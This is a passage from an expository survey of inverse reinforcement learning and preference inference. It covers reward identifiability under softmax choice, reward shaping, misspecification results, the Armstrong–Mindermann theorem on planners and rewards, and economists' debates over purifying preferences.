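All of these methods return a reward that fits the agent's behaviour, and more data usually makes the estimate more precise. But even an observer who had unlimited data and knew that the agent follows the softmax rule could not determine its reward, although she would know exactly how often it takes each action in each state.

Under softmax choice, the frequencies of two actions a and b in the same state satisfy

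σ log(π(a | s)/π(b | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

so they determine how much better one action is than the other, and nothing more. Adding 100 to every Q value in a state would change none of the frequencies. Each Q value also combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes later, and the frequencies do not separate the two. Economists would say that the data identify differences in action values but not rewards.

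Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns with the number of data. With n states and k actions, the frequencies supply n(k − 1) independent numbers, since those in each state add up to 1. An observer who has to infer the agent's beliefs and discount factor as well as its reward has 1 + n(k − 1) + n²k unknowns, even if she measures rewards relative to one action in each state. For the agent that moves between two places, L and R, this gives 11 unknowns and 2 data. Four of the unknowns are redundant because probabilities add up to 1, but 2 data cannot determine the other 7. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, make the same comparison for an observer who already knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor. She has nk unknown rewards and n(k − 1) data, which leaves n free numbers, one for each state.

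### Rewards that fit equally well

These free numbers have a definite form. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and let

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s), summing over the next states s′

An agent with reward r_h behaves exactly like one with reward r. If it passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra terms add up to

(γh(s₁) − h(s₀)) + γ(γh(s₂) − h(s₁)) + … = −h(s₀)

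because everything after the first h cancels. The agent is already in s₀ when it chooses, so it can do nothing about this amount. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999 for agents that always take a best action, and called the change potential-based shaping. The same holds for softmax agents, since shaping shifts all the Q values in a state equally.

Suppose again that the agent heads for R 90% of the time from either place, with σ = 1 and γ = 0.9. If its reward depends only on where it is, the reward is 2.44 higher at R than at L (first row below). Setting h to 0 at L and 2.44 at R gives the rewards in the second row, and raising h at R to 24.4 gives those in the third.

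| What the agent likes | From L, head for L | From L, head for R | From R, head for L | From R, head for R | Heads for R if the route works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being at R | 0 | 0 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 75% |
| Heading for R | 0 | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 90% |
| Setting off from L to R, and not setting off back | 0 | 21.97 | −21.97 | 0 | Over 99.9% |

All three rewards make the agent head for R exactly 90% of the time, but they lead to different behaviour once the environment changes. In the last column, heading for R succeeds only half the time, and the agent otherwise ends up at L. An agent that likes being at R now has less reason to head there, while one that likes heading there has as much reason as before.

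Cao and colleagues prove that for softmax agents there are no other rewards to consider. The observer can choose any value v(s) for every state, and exactly one reward then gives the agent those values and the policy she observed:

r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The simplest choice is v = 0 everywhere, which leaves r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s), the stand-in reward that van der Laan and colleagues use. In the example, this reward is the second row of the table with 2.30 subtracted from every entry. It fits any softmax agent perfectly, but it attaches all the reward to the actions themselves, so it implies that the agent will behave the same way when its actions start to have different results. Economists associate this kind of failure with Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy does.

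An observer could use a rule to select one of the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, select one by least squares and prove how quickly an estimate of it improves with more data. They are clear that this does not remove the ambiguity. The agent's own reward may be a different one that also fits.

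### Assumptions that settle the reward

She could instead assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-place example, this leaves only the first row of the table, because the agent controls where it goes. If day and night alternated whatever the agent did, she could not learn from its choices how much it likes daylight.

Economists more often assume that they know the reward of one reference action in every state. Kang sets out why this is enough. If the reference action a₀ has reward 0, then

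V(s) = γ Σ p(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′) − σ log π(a₀ | s)

This equation contains no unknown rewards, so the observer can solve it for V. She can then compute every Q value from the frequencies and subtract the discounted value of the next state to get the reward. Rust models a manager who maintains bus engines. The reference action is to replace the engine, and the model includes the cost of a new one.

Kang describes this assumption as a normalisation that does not restrict what the agent could prefer, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". They disagree mostly about how the answer will be used. Some reward satisfies the assumption whatever the agent does, so the assumption does no harm if the environment stays the same. But suppose the observer assumes that heading for L earns 0 from either place. The equation then gives V = 23.0 in both places and a reward of 2.20 for heading for R,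 as in the second row of the table. If the agent actually likes being at R, the observer will predict 90% when the route becomes unreliable, but the right answer is 75%.

Both approaches also require her to know what the agent believes. The usual assumption is rational expectations, which means that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. She can estimate those probabilities from what followed each action. If the agent wrongly thought that the route to R worked only half the time, and still headed for R 90% of the time, being at R would have to be worth 4.88 more than being at L, rather than 2.44 more. When the reward is obvious, as in a game that the player wants to win, choices can instead reveal beliefs.

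The analyst does not always have to assume the discount factor. Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 proof by Abbring and Daljord that choices can determine it under rational expectations, given certain restrictions on the reward. They also cite 2024 work in which observing experts with different planning horizons determines both the rewards and the discount factors.

A deadline can help too. Suppose the agent's task ends on a known date, with nothing to gain afterwards, and its reward is the same at every step. At the last step there is no future to consider, so its choices depend only on the immediate reward. An agent that likes being at R has no reason to head there and does so half the time, while one that likes heading for R still does so 90% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that a deadline determines the reward up to a constant if the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps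 and its possible plans divide its time among the states in enough different ways. (Adding a constant to every reward changes no choice, so nobody could hope for more.)

### Watching the agent in two environments

If different rewards imply different behaviour in a new environment, the observer can try to tell them apart by watching the agent there. In the example, let c = h(R) − h(L), which is 0, 2.44 and 24.4 in the three rows. When the route works half the time, the log odds that the agent heads for R are ln 3 + 0.45c. Each value of c gives a different frequency, so seeing the agent head for R 75% of the time would identify the first row, where c = 0.

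Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose two softmax agents have the same reward but face different transition probabilities p and q, or have different discount factors γ and δ. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = u(s) − δ Σ q(s′ | s, a) u(s′), for every s and a

holds only when at least one of the functions w and u is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition more plainly: the observer fails if shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second can produce the same result. With many actions the condition usually holds, since there is an equation for every state and action but only two unknowns for every state. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse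 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also treats three environments, as well as experts who differ only in how much they discount the future.

The theorem assumes that the reward is the same in both environments. This seems safe for a robot moved to another room, but it is less safe for people, who may care about the circumstances of a choice, like the guest who takes the small apple out of politeness.

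The environments must also differ enough that small errors in measuring the agent's behaviour don't greatly change the result. If the route to R worked 99% of the time instead of half the time, the two environments would still satisfy the condition. But misjudging the agent's choice frequency in the second one by a tenth of a percentage point would change the inferred worth of being at R by about 1.2, half its true value. With a route that works half the time, the same error would change it by about 0.01.

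Some environments are more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids that have the same kinds of cell in different layouts. A learner taught in the first grid recovers a reward that works in both, while a learner taught only in the second may fail in the first, even with unlimited feedback.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the observer choose which environments to watch the expert in, because expert demonstrations are expensive. Their method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then selects the ones that should most reduce uncertainty about it. They prove that the resulting reward transfers to any transition probabilities, and that how fast the estimate improves does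 not depend on the number of available environments.

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) address a different shortage in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: a single agent may never visit some of the states that would matter after a change. They pool data from many agents with different rewards in one environment and assume that these rewards are combinations of a few common components, so that one agent's visits can fill gaps in another's record. This assumption is plausible for the viewers of a streaming service, but it would fail for someone with a taste that nobody else shares.

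### Predictions that survive without the full reward

The observer does not need these assumptions to compare policies in the present environment, because any reward that fits the behaviour, such as the stand-in, is enough. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that this remains true if the agent starts from a different state.

The observer can also predict the effect of a known charge or subsidy on an action. If r and r_h differ only by shaping, they still differ only by shaping after she subtracts the same charge from both. Suppose the agent loses 1 unit of reward each time it heads for R. All three rows of the table then imply that it will do so 77% of the time. Rawat and Rust report that economists have identified whole classes of predictions that stay the same whichever of these rewards the observer selects, as well as others that change.

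### When the choice rule is wrong

The results so far assume that the observer has the correct rule for how the agent chooses. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the assumed rule will never be correct for people, except perhaps in very narrow settings, since a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. The important question is therefore whether a nearly correct rule leads to a nearly correct reward.

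Their 2023 paper makes this precise. Suppose the observer assumes a rule f while the agent follows a rule g. With unlimited data, she ends up with a reward R₁ for which f(R₁) is the observed policy, and that policy is really g(R₂), where R₂ is the true reward. Her rule is robust to the error if R₁ and R₂ are equivalent whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂). (The full definition also requires that f would give an equivalent reward if it were correct, and that it can produce every policy that g can.)

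Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether two reward functions are equivalent. The weaker standard requires them to have the same optimal policies. The stronger standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters to a helper who cannot achieve the best policy and must choose among worse ones.

| Rule the observer assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
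|---|---|---|
| Always a best action | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even without an error |
| Softmax, planning as if it will make no later mistakes | Any rule on which the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong noise scale |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

For example, an agent might choose the best action 80% of the time, however much worse the other actions are. An observer who assumes softmax will identify the best action in every state. But she will think the agent's serious and trivial mistakes are equally bad, because it makes them equally often, so she may misjudge which of two imperfect policies it would prefer.

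A wrong noise scale is harmless because it only stretches or shrinks the whole reward. But the woman watching the walker had fixed two of the three utilities, so a different noise scale changed her estimate of the third.

None of the three rules is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that keeping these errors small does not guarantee similar rewards, although they had expected in 2023 that it would.

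### How large the damage can be

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no standard with a distance between rewards. It first removes shaping and other differences that never affect how policies are ranked, then rescales what remains to a standard size and measures how far apart the results are. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. At 0.5 the rewards are roughly unrelated, as most pairs are. A choice rule is ε-robust to an error if the error never puts the inferred reward further than ε from the true one.

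They prove that continuous choice rules, including softmax and maximum entropy, are never robust to small changes in the observed policy. For example, the two-place agent heads for R 50.2% of the time if being at R is worth 0.01 more than being at L, and 49.8% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. These nearly identical policies come from exactly opposite rewards. Fixing the overall size of the reward does not help, because shaping terms that affect no choice could make up nearly all of that size.

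This is less worrying than it sounds, because an agent that heads for R 50.2% of the time has a very weak preference about where it is, relative to the noise in its choices. An observer who sees an agent go to R 90% of the time won't get the order of its preferences wrong.

The results on discount factors and transition probabilities are more surprising. However small the error, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible. Suppose the agent is indifferent between the two places and really discounts at 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.91. She could explain its behaviour with these rewards:

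| | Head for L | Head for R |
|---|---|---|
| From L | 0 | 910 |
| From R | −1,000 | −90 |

With a discount factor of 0.91, the large numbers cancel and the agent goes each way half the time, as she observed. With the true factor of 0.9, they leave a difference of 10, so an agent with this reward would head for R about 22,000 times as often as for L. A helper who acted on this reward would keep taking the agent to R, although the agent is indifferent.

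An observer would have to be unlucky or careless to settle on that reward. If she had assumed that reward depends only on the state, she would have correctly inferred indifference. For the agent that heads for R 90% of the time, the same error in the discount factor would change her estimate of the reward gap only from 2.44 to 2.41. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their definition covers the worst case, and that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of these results if the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. So the theorems show that a nearly correct rule is not enough by itself. How far an observer goes wrong depends on which rewards she considers and how she chooses among them.

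### Misjudging what the agent can do, knows and plans

Steinhardt and Evans describe more ordinary mistakes an observer can make. She may be wrong about which actions the agent could have taken. If she thinks it could have done something that was in fact impossible, she may conclude that it strongly prefers not to. She may also be wrong about what counts as an action. If someone attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex, it isn't clear that the blow reveals anything about his values, but labelling it as an action in software assumes that it does.

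Errors about what the agent knows are probably more common. If a woman walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew this will infer that she wanted a walk, when she wanted a drink. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. If a man keeps forgetting his passwords, an algorithm that assumes he remembers them could infer that he likes resetting them.

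Steinhardt and Evans give an example of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. A fully rational agent would do it on the first day or never, because waiting gains nothing. An observer who assumes softmax choice is therefore very confident after six days that Alice does not care about the task. When Alice finally does it, the observer's estimate returns to about where it started, since the only explanation left is that she chooses almost at random. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to the immediate present, never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care.

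The last error concerns long-term plans. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. An observer who thinks he enjoys boring work will predict his behaviour correctly on 99% of days. An observer who understands the goal could do better, but if she gets a few small details of the plan wrong, she may predict less accurately than the first. Choosing the more accurate model would then mean choosing the one that is completely wrong about what he wants.

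Richer data might expose the mistake. An observer who knew that a man was studying for an exam, for example, could predict which chapters he opens. Steinhardt and Evans think relying on richer data is reasonable but not certain to work. Linguists had good grounds for thinking that sentences have a tree structure, yet for a long time models that ignored this structure predicted the next word better than models that used it. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as whether the man turns up on day 100. The observer would then need some idea of what his goal might be and a record that follows him long enough to include that day.

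## Proofs and arguments when the agent's rationality is unknown

So far the observer has assumed a choice rule, whether or not it was correct. Without further assumptions, she cannot learn both the rule and the reward from the agent's behaviour, however much of it she observes.

### Doing better than the agent

In what AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls the easy goal inference problem, we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we must find any reasonable account of roughly what the person wants. The problem is easy only in that we don't have to gather data or limit computation. Christiano still considers it far from solved, and very hard even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

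A machine with this table could imitate the person perfectly. If the person were a mayor who built a road that soon filled with traffic, the machine would build the same road. To do better than her, a machine has to work out whether she misjudged the traffic or didn't mind it. Its model of her mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair", therefore determines which parts of her behaviour it keeps and which it discards.

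Predictive accuracy, the usual basis for choosing between models, does not help here, because a model on which the mayor blundered and a model on which she got what she wanted can both reproduce the table exactly. Christiano also doubts that describing all the ways people fall short of rationality is any easier than describing everything they do. Human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, so the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which we do not want a machine to pursue on our behalf.

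He accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company.

### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem mathematically. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, the function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and all of her biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if

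p(R) = π

The observer knows π completely, so she can't learn anything more by watching. She only has to choose among the compatible pairs.

Armstrong's example in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* is an agent called H with two buttons. H presses the first button until someone else presses a switch called X, then presses the second button until someone presses X again, and so on. That is H's whole program. At least five descriptions fit it:

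| What X might be | What H wants | How H chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Brain surgery against H's will | To press the first button | Well, except when the surgery overrides it |
| Relief from tiresome social obligations | To press the second button | Well, but only when free of the obligations |
| A change in what H enjoys | To press the first button, and after X the second | Always well |
| Any of these | To press whichever button it isn't pressing | Always as badly as possible |
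| Any of these | Nothing | By a fixed routine |

The general theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy. To prove this for any policy π and reward R, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward. Then p(R) = π. Conversely, any planner that can produce π does so for some reward.

This is a much greater ambiguity than the one that remains when the observer knows the choice rule. An observer who knew that the agent made softmax choices could narrow its reward down to a family of rewards that differ only by shaping, and could often narrow it further by watching the agent in a second environment. A second environment does not help if the planner is unknown, because the planner could be good in one environment and terrible in the other. Nor would it help to use Bayes' rule. To work out how probable the behaviour is under a given reward, the observer must average over planners,

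P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summing over the planners p

and she cannot start without a prior P(p), which is an opinion about how rational the agent is likely to be.

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how much a helper could lose by acting without knowing the reward. A policy's regret is the best policy's value minus its own, both measured by the true reward. They use a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 about machines with corrupted reward signals. The theorem implies that, for any policy the helper follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the greatest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

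The proof uses the reward with the largest gap between the best and worst policies. If the helper's policy is in the lower half of that gap, the helper loses at least half the gap. If it is in the upper half, reversing the sign of the reward makes the best policy the worst, and the helper again loses at least half. For example, suppose a helper has to press one of two buttons, and the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. The most it can lose is 2. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

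Like the results on misspecification, this is a worst case. It assumes that the helper can't rule out any reward, though most people would rule some out. The natural way to do so is to argue that the strange descriptions of H, or of a person, are needlessly complicated.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest one. Occam's razor, as this principle is known, is often enough to escape theorems of this kind. Armstrong originally thought that it might work here too, but it does not rule out even three absurd pairs:

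- The indifferent planner follows π whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero everywhere. This person wants nothing.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. This person wants to do exactly what she does.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. This person hates everything she does and always does it.

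The standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Take any pair compatible with π, including the sensible one that we would like to find. A few extra lines of code apply its planner to its reward, which gives π. A few more lines turn π into any of the three absurd pairs. So for some constant c,

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c

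This is true even when the pair on the right is the simplest, so the complexity of each absurd pair is within c of the minimum.

A fourth pair is more worrying because it is not obviously absurd. It consists of the reward −R and the planner −p, which treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R). If a man really wants to be healthy but can't resist cake, the reversed description is that he wants to be ill but usually acts against that aim, except when he eats cake. The two descriptions differ in length by at most c, and a helper that accepted the second would try to make him ill.

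These results are proved, but they depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of characters to write. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the language to be c-reasonable, which means that converting a compatible pair into one of the four others never adds more than c to its length. They leave it to intuition how small c should be. In ordinary languages the conversions take only a few lines, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

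The size of c also matters because, under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves a description's probability, so a difference of only 20 bits makes one description a million times as probable as another. A referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, complained that the draft gave no upper limit on c (NeurIPS, 2018). This is a fair objection to calling the complexities "comparable". But a large difference would help the sensible pair only if the language favoured it, and a language that records penalties instead of rewards might favour its opposite.

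Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much either. Counting running time as well as length would penalise the greedy planner if it has to run π once for every available action, but the indifferent planner runs π only once. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the explanation that the person wants nothing, and limiting only the planner's complexity allows the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three, but not a mixture that treats the person as indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

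One might object that this argument proves too much, because it also applies to physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and by the same reasoning a division whose "law" outputs the whole history is nearly as short as any other. Physicists can accept this because both divisions predict the same events, but a helper can't, because it will act on the reward and try to correct the planner.

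### Whether the sensible pair is complicated

The proofs show that simplicity does not single out the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complicated than the absurd ones, so simplicity counts against it. Their arguments for this are informal, because a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and having one would probably already solve the problem.

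They first point out that a sensible pair has to contain a great deal of information, because it implies how large a mistake the person is making in every situation. For example, it would have to include why an irrelevant number sways people more when they are buying chocolate than when they are buying wine, and how strongly it sways this particular buyer. The absurd pairs need none of this detail, because no action is a mistake under the greedy description and every action is a mistake under the anti-greedy one.

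That alone would not make the sensible pair longer than the policy, which already contains a lot of information about how people respond to irrelevant numbers. So they also argue that the pair contains information that the policy lacks, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about what is irrational. In one study from 1984, Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox. Their subjects disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions can affect how people describe their own values. To specify one sensible pair, then, we would have to decide many things that we can't learn from the person's behaviour.

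Finally, they mention that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success. This is weaker evidence, since even a simple theory can be hard to find.

The referee who asked about the constant also thought the draft had merely assumed that the sensible pair was complex, but found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. Another referee objected that the paper made strong claims without studying actual human behaviour, and that existing methods work well enough despite the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann may disagree with this referee less than it seems. They agree that current methods can do well on well-specified problems, and an imitator can do well without finding the right reward.

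If the conjecture is false, the sensible pair is one of several short ones, and the observer still has no grounds for choosing it.

### How people manage it

People can judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. For example, if a man turns red, shouts and throws a punch, almost everyone, including the man himself, will conclude that he is angry.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so we must all be relying on shared assumptions that we did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* defines them more exactly as assumptions that distinguish between planner-reward pairs that generate the same policy. One candidate is the assumption that people's regrets are accurate. Someone who says "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it" is telling us about her planner, while someone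 who regrets only how things turned out is telling us about her reward.

Armstrong suggests that our idea of rationality is mostly a theory of what should not matter. Nobody thinks it irrational to want cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch, because the time of day is a good reason to want different food. He imagines three shoppers who each offer more for a product, the first after hearing a high random number, the second after the seller compliments her, and the third when the exchange will be broadcast to the world. He considers the first biased, the third perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between. All three behave the same way, but the compliment and the broadcast involve feelings and social standing, which play a large part in the stories we tell about ourselves, while random numbers play none.

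A reader of the post applied this to money pumps, which are circular series of trades that leave people poorer. Someone who enjoyed trading in circles would be paying for entertainment. We can call the trades a mistake only if we also assume that people don't care about this sort of thing.

We can also predict what people want in situations they have never faced. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) is highly confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health. Similarly, if Miriam gets a flu shot, we infer that she wants to avoid flu and can predict how she feels about other ways of avoiding it. De Font-Reaulx argues that machines should likewise infer values from other values, which would let them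 learn much more from a small sample of behaviour. But the inference assumes that people want whatever serves their more basic ends. It can extend a sensible description of Miriam once we have one, but it would extend the reversed description just as easily.

A more radical reply is that H has no preferences at all. One commenter on the button example compared H to a retractable pen, which leaves marks on paper until someone presses a button, and asked what the pen values. Armstrong replied by asking what an agent must be like for that question to apply. He noted that many of our less examined values behave much like H's and shift with influences that may or may not be relevant. Another commenter thought a chess program would be a better example because it plans ahead. Armstrong answered that if a program protects its bishops too carefully, its goal may be to keep them, or its goal may be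 to win and a bug makes it overrate them.

### Evidence besides behaviour

In the theorems, the observer knows everything a person would do, but not how the person would decide to do it. Perhaps the observer should examine the person's brain to find out.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which reading the agent's program seems to help. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the four tens. The two rewards are exact opposites for this hand, and Alice is rational under either. If we could read her program and saw that it estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were above half, we would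 conclude that she was playing for money.

But we would be assuming that the variable named "card estimate" really is an estimate based on the cards. A brain has no named variables, so someone has to decide which activity counts as an estimate and which as a wish. The difficulty is clearer with H, because we know its entire program and still can't tell what it wants.

If Alice tells us her preferences, we still have to interpret her statements as behaviour, because people lie, mislead and misunderstand themselves. We could train a machine to recognise lies from labelled examples, but the labels would also be human statements. Armstrong concludes that we have to start from some human judgements. He would begin with the main emotions and stories through which people understand themselves, and use these to interpret their other answers.

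Another suggestion is to watch how people's choices change over time. A commenter on the button example imagined a small child who repeatedly chooses between a cupcake and a cricket. At first the child eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time the child reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. If we assume that people learn from experience, the child seems to have preferred the cupcake all along, and we don't have to assume that the early choices were rational.

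*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) works out how much an observer could learn in this way. If she knows only that the agent is a no-regret learner, roughly meaning that its average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero, she can discover its favourite action in each state and, in general, nothing else. She would learn that the child likes cupcakes best, but not whether it prefers crickets to carrots. If she assumes that the agent makes softmax choices, she can estimate the whole reward function, and her accuracy depends on how often the agent visited each state. But a perfect softmax chooser would already have to know exactly how good each action is, which is an odd assumption about a learner.

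Observing how an agent learns does not avoid the theorem either. The policy covers what the agent would do after any history, so it already includes everything the child would learn. The extra information comes from assuming that experience moves people towards what they want. That assumption is plausible for cupcakes, but a gambler who bets more every month has also been learning from experience, and we might not want to infer that he wanted to gamble all along.

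Behaviour alone is not enough to infer an agent's preferences, so *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the planner from cases where the reward is known. This requires someone to know those rewards already, and to assume that the same planner applies to agents whose rewards are unknown.

A machine that already understood human concepts might need only a short normative assumption to infer preferences, such as an instruction to read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true. This instruction is normative because the machine would take its idea of a mistake from psychologists. The theorem does not rule out this approach, because it limits only what follows from behaviour and simplicity alone, and the instruction adds human judgements. However, psychologists may not agree enough for the instruction to give a definite answer.

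### Purified preferences

Economists have a similar dispute about whether they can correct for mistakes when inferring people's preferences. In a well-known experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being given a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, so one of these prices may be a mistake, but the experiment does not show which.

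Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would choose with perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In the terms used above, the inner agent has the reward, and the shell biases the planner. They object that there is no psychological evidence for the inner agent. Psychologists have to explain good reasoning as well as bad, and the same mental processes may be responsible for both.

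Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden imagine a man called Joe who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. Even if Joe had Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, the position of the cake might still affect his choice. If his reasons do not settle whether cake is better than fruit, he makes no error by taking whichever catches his eye. Armstrong and Mindermann raise a different problem. They show that an observer could not identify the true preference from behaviour, whereas Joe may not have one.

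Infante and colleagues also criticise a method that closely resembles inferring a planner and then removing its biases. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, replaces the distorted probability weights with the correct ones, and chooses the best treatment according to the corrected preferences. But suppose the patient has Allais's preferences, and so gives more weight to the difference between 99% and 100% than to the difference between 10% and 11%. He behaves as if he had misjudged the probabilities, but he has not. The survey stated them all, and if we asked him how likely an outcome was, he would presumably repeat the figure he had just read.

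Savage first answered Allais's questions in a way that contradicted his own axioms. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered lottery tickets, changed his second answer and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues point out that he could equally have become consistent by changing his first answer instead.

They do not object to every correction. If two companies sell the same electricity, someone who picks the more expensive tariff has probably made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively. They also accept that a doctor might need to tidy up a patient's answers to make any decision, much as an economist might assign one address to a person with two homes, but neither should claim to have discovered a hidden truth.

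Defenders of preference purification, such as Hausman, deny that it requires an inner agent. Hausman describes a woman who cares about her health but sometimes goes on sugar binges, which she immediately regrets. It seems obvious that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, explains this with structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she arrived at them. Her purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes fit together but were otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. She intends to stay healthy and believes that this means choosing fruit, so choosing cake does not fit with her intention and belief.

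This answers the charge of inventing an inner agent, but the ambiguity returns. The woman could also become coherent by making a different single change, giving up her intention to stay healthy, and then there would be nothing wrong with the cake. Beck chooses between the two changes by appealing to the widely accepted platitude that health is generally good for us. This is a sensible normative assumption, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say we need. But Beck accepts that if the woman consistently preferred cake and had no conflicting attitudes, her preference would be good evidence that cake was good for her.

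### Two accounts of the same mind

Two descriptions of a person can imply exactly the same behaviour but different preferences, even if both are sensible. Aronowitz argues in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* that almost every theory of approximate rationality has a rival that attributes different preferences to the agent and that no observation could distinguish from it.

Aronowitz's example is a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles, but leans towards the Xi'an noodles after noticing a third dish, Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than the Xi'an noodles. In what Aronowitz calls the structural model, the diner has a fixed ranking of the dishes but can consult it only through noisy impressions. Noticing that the Xi'an noodles are clearly better than something similar gives her a hint that they rank highly. In the dispositional model, she has no hidden ranking, and her preference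 is just her tendency to come up with one answer or another in a given setting. Aronowitz compares this to a board of pegs that makes falling balls pile up in a bell curve, although nothing in the board represents a bell curve.

The structural and dispositional models use the same equations and predict the same orders. In the structural model, the diner's preferences are consistent but she does not always act on them, while in the dispositional model she always acts on her preferences but they change with the menu. If the hidden ranking puts Xi'an noodles first, a friend ordering for her should choose them from either menu under the structural model, but should choose eggplant from the shorter menu under the dispositional one.

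Decision theory does not settle which model is right, because it describes what an ideal agent chooses, not where in the agent the preferences are. Brain scans might not settle it either, since we would first need to know what counts as a preference in the brain. Preferring the simplest model helps only in extreme cases. It would be natural to credit people with a fixed preference ranking if they were almost perfectly consistent, but not if they were wildly erratic, and real people are somewhere in between.

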